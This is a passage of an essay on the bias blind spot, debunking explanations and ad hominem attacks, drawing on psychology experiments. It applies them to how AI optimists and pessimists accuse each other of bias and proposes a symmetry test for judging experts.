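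People also tend to explain other people's actions by their character and overlook their circumstances. In Ballantyne's example, onlookers may think a cyclist who crashes is reckless when he is a careful rider who was late for an appointment. A critic might similarly attribute an executive's silence about risk to greed when the executive's lawyers had told him not to comment.

### The bias blind spot

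Ballantyne's doubts draw on psychological research into what people believe about bias. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), the psychologists Pronin, Lin and Ross described eight common biases to 24 Stanford students without calling them biases. One was the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75.

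Stanford students might just think they are cleverer than most Americans, so another 30 compared themselves with their classmates instead. The gap shrank but didn't disappear (5.05 for themselves, 5.85 for classmates). The students said they procrastinated and feared public speaking at least as much as others did, which suggests that they weren't just boasting. People don't notice self-interest changing their opinions the way they notice themselves putting off an essay.

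Explaining a bias to people didn't make most of them admit to it. Another 91 students compared themselves with the average Stanford student on qualities such as objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better. They then read that 70 to 80% of people overrate themselves in this way. Only 24% of the 79 said an objective measure would rate them less favorably, while 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest.

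The study closest to a real dispute involved 20 pairs of strangers who took a supposed test of social intelligence. The experimenter secretly assigned one member of each pair a high score and the other a low one. In 15 pairs, the member with the high score thought the test more valid than their partner did. The researchers then described this bias to these 30 people and asked them to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much the scores had influenced their own opinion of the test and their partner's. The average rating was 4.30 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves.

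Most of that difference came from people with high scores, who rated the influence on their partner at 5.00 and on themselves at 3.67. People with low scores saw hardly any difference. Rejecting an unwelcome test evidently looks more biased than accepting a welcome one, though both opinions depended on a score the experimenter had assigned at random. Similarly, when an AI company publishes a reassuring safety test, a pessimist who rejects it may look more biased than an optimist who accepts it.

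The test scores really had influenced both partners, so the participants were right to suspect each other and wrong mainly in excusing themselves. These results therefore don't show that people judge others badly. In the AI dispute, each side may likewise be largely right about the other's biases. But people can also be too cynical, and Ballantyne cites experiments in which participants expected others to be more biased than they really were.

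Disagreement alone can lead people to suspect their opponents of bias. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, explain this by naive realism, the conviction that one sees the world as it is. Someone with this conviction expects other reasonable people to agree with her once they have the same information. If they still disagree, she looks for something that has distorted their view. In a 2005 study that Ballantyne describes, American and Canadian students who opposed the invasion of Iraq attributed President Bush's actions more to self-interest than supporters did. This suggests that people's theories about someone's motives depend partly on whether they agree with him, though the study can't settle who was right about Bush.

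Later researchers have confirmed that people see themselves as less biased than others, but have questioned why. In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the original studies in three preregistered experiments with 969 people and found a gap of about one standard deviation. FORRT's replication database entry, *The Bias Blind Spot*, nevertheless records the outcome as mixed. Unlike the students in the original studies, these participants also claimed to have fewer ordinary shortcomings than other people, though that gap was smaller.

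*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) raises a more serious challenge. In most of these studies, participants read that people in general show a certain bias and then rate the average person. They may give the average person a high rating because a psychologist has just told them to expect one. The description is much weaker evidence about any one participant, so participants have more freedom in rating themselves. If so, self-ratings should vary more than ratings of others, and most people should rate others above the middle of the scale.

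Mandel and colleagues found both patterns in two experiments with 1,057 people. In the first experiment, 74% rated the average respondent above the midpoint, but only 50% rated themselves above it. They found little support for the theory, which Ballantyne relies on, that people miss their own biases because they look inward for them. Participants who relied more on looking inward to judge themselves showed a slightly larger gap between their ratings of others and of themselves, but this explained only about 1% of the variation. People who did better on a reasoning test also showed slightly larger gaps, and not because they were less biased. Being clever therefore doesn't seem to give AI researchers on either side much protection against missing their own biases.

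This explanation fits the pairs of strangers less well, because each person was judging one particular partner whose score and opinion they could see. But that study was small, and when the researchers asked directly about a "self-protective" tendency, the difference between people's answers about themselves and about their partners could easily have been due to chance. Mandel and colleagues' explanation may also apply outside the laboratory. Someone who has read twenty columns about the biases of AI executives might call them biased mainly because the columnists did.

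The word "bias" may make matters worse. *Bias*, a review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that he distinguishes an insulting sense of the word from a harmless one, in which a coin or a weather forecasting method can be biased. Pronin and colleagues surveyed 76 airport travelers, who on average rated themselves somewhat less prone than other travelers to biases that reflect badly on a person, but about equally prone to more forgivable ones. A forecaster may therefore find it easier to hear that her last ten estimates were too high than that she is biased.

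### Explanations that sound like malfunctions

Even if an accuser correctly identifies the cause of a belief, listeners have to decide whether that cause discredits it. In *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo studied how people decide this in five experiments with American adults recruited online.

In the first, 173 people read about Michael, who learns that a certain brain region was active when he expressed a belief, such as that God exists or that germs cause some diseases. They then rated how his confidence should change, on a scale from -3 to 3. On average, they thought he should become more confident (1.36) if they had read that activity in the region usually accompanies true beliefs, and less confident (-0.40) if they had read that it usually accompanies false ones. Both answers fit Kahane's schema. But they also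 thought Michael should become more confident (0.83) when they learned only that the region is associated with beliefs on that subject, which is no evidence that his belief is true.

Plunkett and colleagues suspected that people assume a healthy process is a reliable one. In the second experiment, 107 people were told explicitly that activity in the region had no connection with whether a belief was true. They still thought Michael should become more confident if the region was working normally (0.75), but not if it was working abnormally (-0.06). The results were similar in the third experiment, in which 258 people read explanations involving genes, styles of thinking or childhood attachment. In the fourth, 196 people read that Michael's belief in God was associated with brain activity that was either common or rare. The activity was also described as either what that part of the brain had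 evolved to do or a defect. How common the activity was made no difference, but proper functioning raised their ratings (0.39) and a defect lowered them (-0.45).

The fifth experiment examined whether people's reactions depend on whose belief is being explained. The researchers asked 539 people to imagine that scientists had found a cause in the brain either for belief in God or for atheism. The cause was normal brain activity in some versions and an abnormality such as "mini-seizures" in others. Participants rated their agreement with seven statements, including that they would accept the finding, that schools could teach it in science classes, and that independent researchers should first replicate it. The researchers combined the answers into a single measure of trust and compared 230 theists with 231 atheists, leaving out 78 people who were in between.

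Atheists trusted the research less when it traced atheism to an abnormality than when it traced atheism to normal brain activity. When the research was about belief in God, they were more skeptical of the normal explanation. Theists were more skeptical than atheists of all the research, but whether the cause was normal made no clear difference to them. The overall effect was small and only atheists clearly showed it, so it isn't safe to assume that both sides of every dispute behave this way.

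Plunkett and colleagues interpret the result as motivated reasoning. A more charitable interpretation is that someone with good reasons to think there is no God should expect belief in God to come from some fault, and so should find that explanation more plausible. A pessimist or an optimist about AI could defend a double standard in the same way. But this defense is close to dogmatic dismissal, since it works only for people who are already right about the disputed question.

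None of the five experiments mentioned AI, money or colleagues, so they can only suggest how people respond to debunking in the AI dispute. They do suggest that an accusation is more persuasive when it makes the cause of a belief sound like an illness, as Hamiel did when he wrote of "AI psychosis". But whether a process is healthy is a poor guide to whether it is off-track, since adopting friends' opinions and hoping for the best are both normal and can both be off-track. If people treat normality as a sign of reliability, they will be too hard on beliefs that sound pathological and too easy on beliefs that come from ordinary conformity.

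### Attacks on motives and attacks on evidence

Accusations about motives can be as persuasive as criticism of the evidence. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 college students a list of unfamiliar or invented scientific claims. In one, a Dr. Martinez claimed that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some claims came with criticism, for example that the study had no control group or that the manufacturer had paid Dr. Martinez as a consultant for more than eight years. The students rated each claim on a six-point scale, and the researchers measured how much each kind of criticism lowered support. They repeated the experiment with 199 adults from 39 American states.

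| Criticism | Fall in support, students | Fall in support, adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist faked data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist faked data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's university had low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

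The differences among the first four rows could be due to chance, as could the small falls in the last two. So telling people that a company had paid the scientist did about as much damage as telling them the research was flawed or even fraudulent. Attacks on competence did almost no damage, which is odd because sloppy research is also unreliable.

The participants had no opinion of their own about foot powder and only Dr. Martinez's word to go on, so his fees were relevant and it wasn't necessarily foolish to consider them. Many people who hear an AI researcher on television are in the same position. The experiment can't show how people react when they already hold strong views, or when they can check an argument for themselves, as they can with Omohundro's. If the pattern holds for AI, pointing out Coxon's remaining shares in OpenAI would discredit him more than calling him entry-level.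 It might also discredit him as much as finding a flaw in his evidence, which takes far more work.

### The symmetry test

People who discount an opponent as biased can ask whether they would accept the same evidence of bias against their own side. A pessimist who thinks LeCun's company disqualifies him should consider whether Amodei's company disqualifies Amodei too. An optimist who thinks Hubinger absorbed his views from his colleagues should consider whether engineers at a company full of optimists did the same. The test also applies to reasons for overlooking bias, so if Hubinger's expertise makes up for his surroundings, LeCun's expertise should count in his favor too.

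A reader who applies a double standard, discounting only one of two opposed experts, will move toward the other even if both are equally biased. The test for a double standard doesn't require her to treat all experts alike, since one may own fifty times as many shares as the other, or may have given up his shares in order to speak. She can also pass the test and still be wrong, because she may be applying a bad theory of bias consistently. Someone who believes every accusation of bias would pass, and so would someone who ignores them all.

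It is also easy to cheat, because the person who decides whether a difference between two experts matters has the blind spot herself and will probably find that her own side's shareholders are different. Comparing the two sides directly may help. *Bias in bias recognition* (Wang and Jeon, 2020) found that the gap between self and others faded when participants predicted their own and other people's thoughts and behavior at the same time. But the gap persisted in Mandel and colleagues' first experiment, where people rated themselves and then immediately rated others, so side-by-side comparison doesn't reliably remove it.

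Ballantyne suggests borrowing from institutions that don't trust people to recognize their own bias. Journal editors and college deans step aside from decisions in which they have an interest, even if they feel they can be fair. A reader can't step aside from her own opinions about AI, but she can ask a friend to describe several experts without saying what any of them believes. One might own $2 million of shares in an AI company, and another might work in an office where everybody agrees with him. The reader writes down how much she would discount each expert's opinion before the friend tells her who is an optimist and who is a pessimist.
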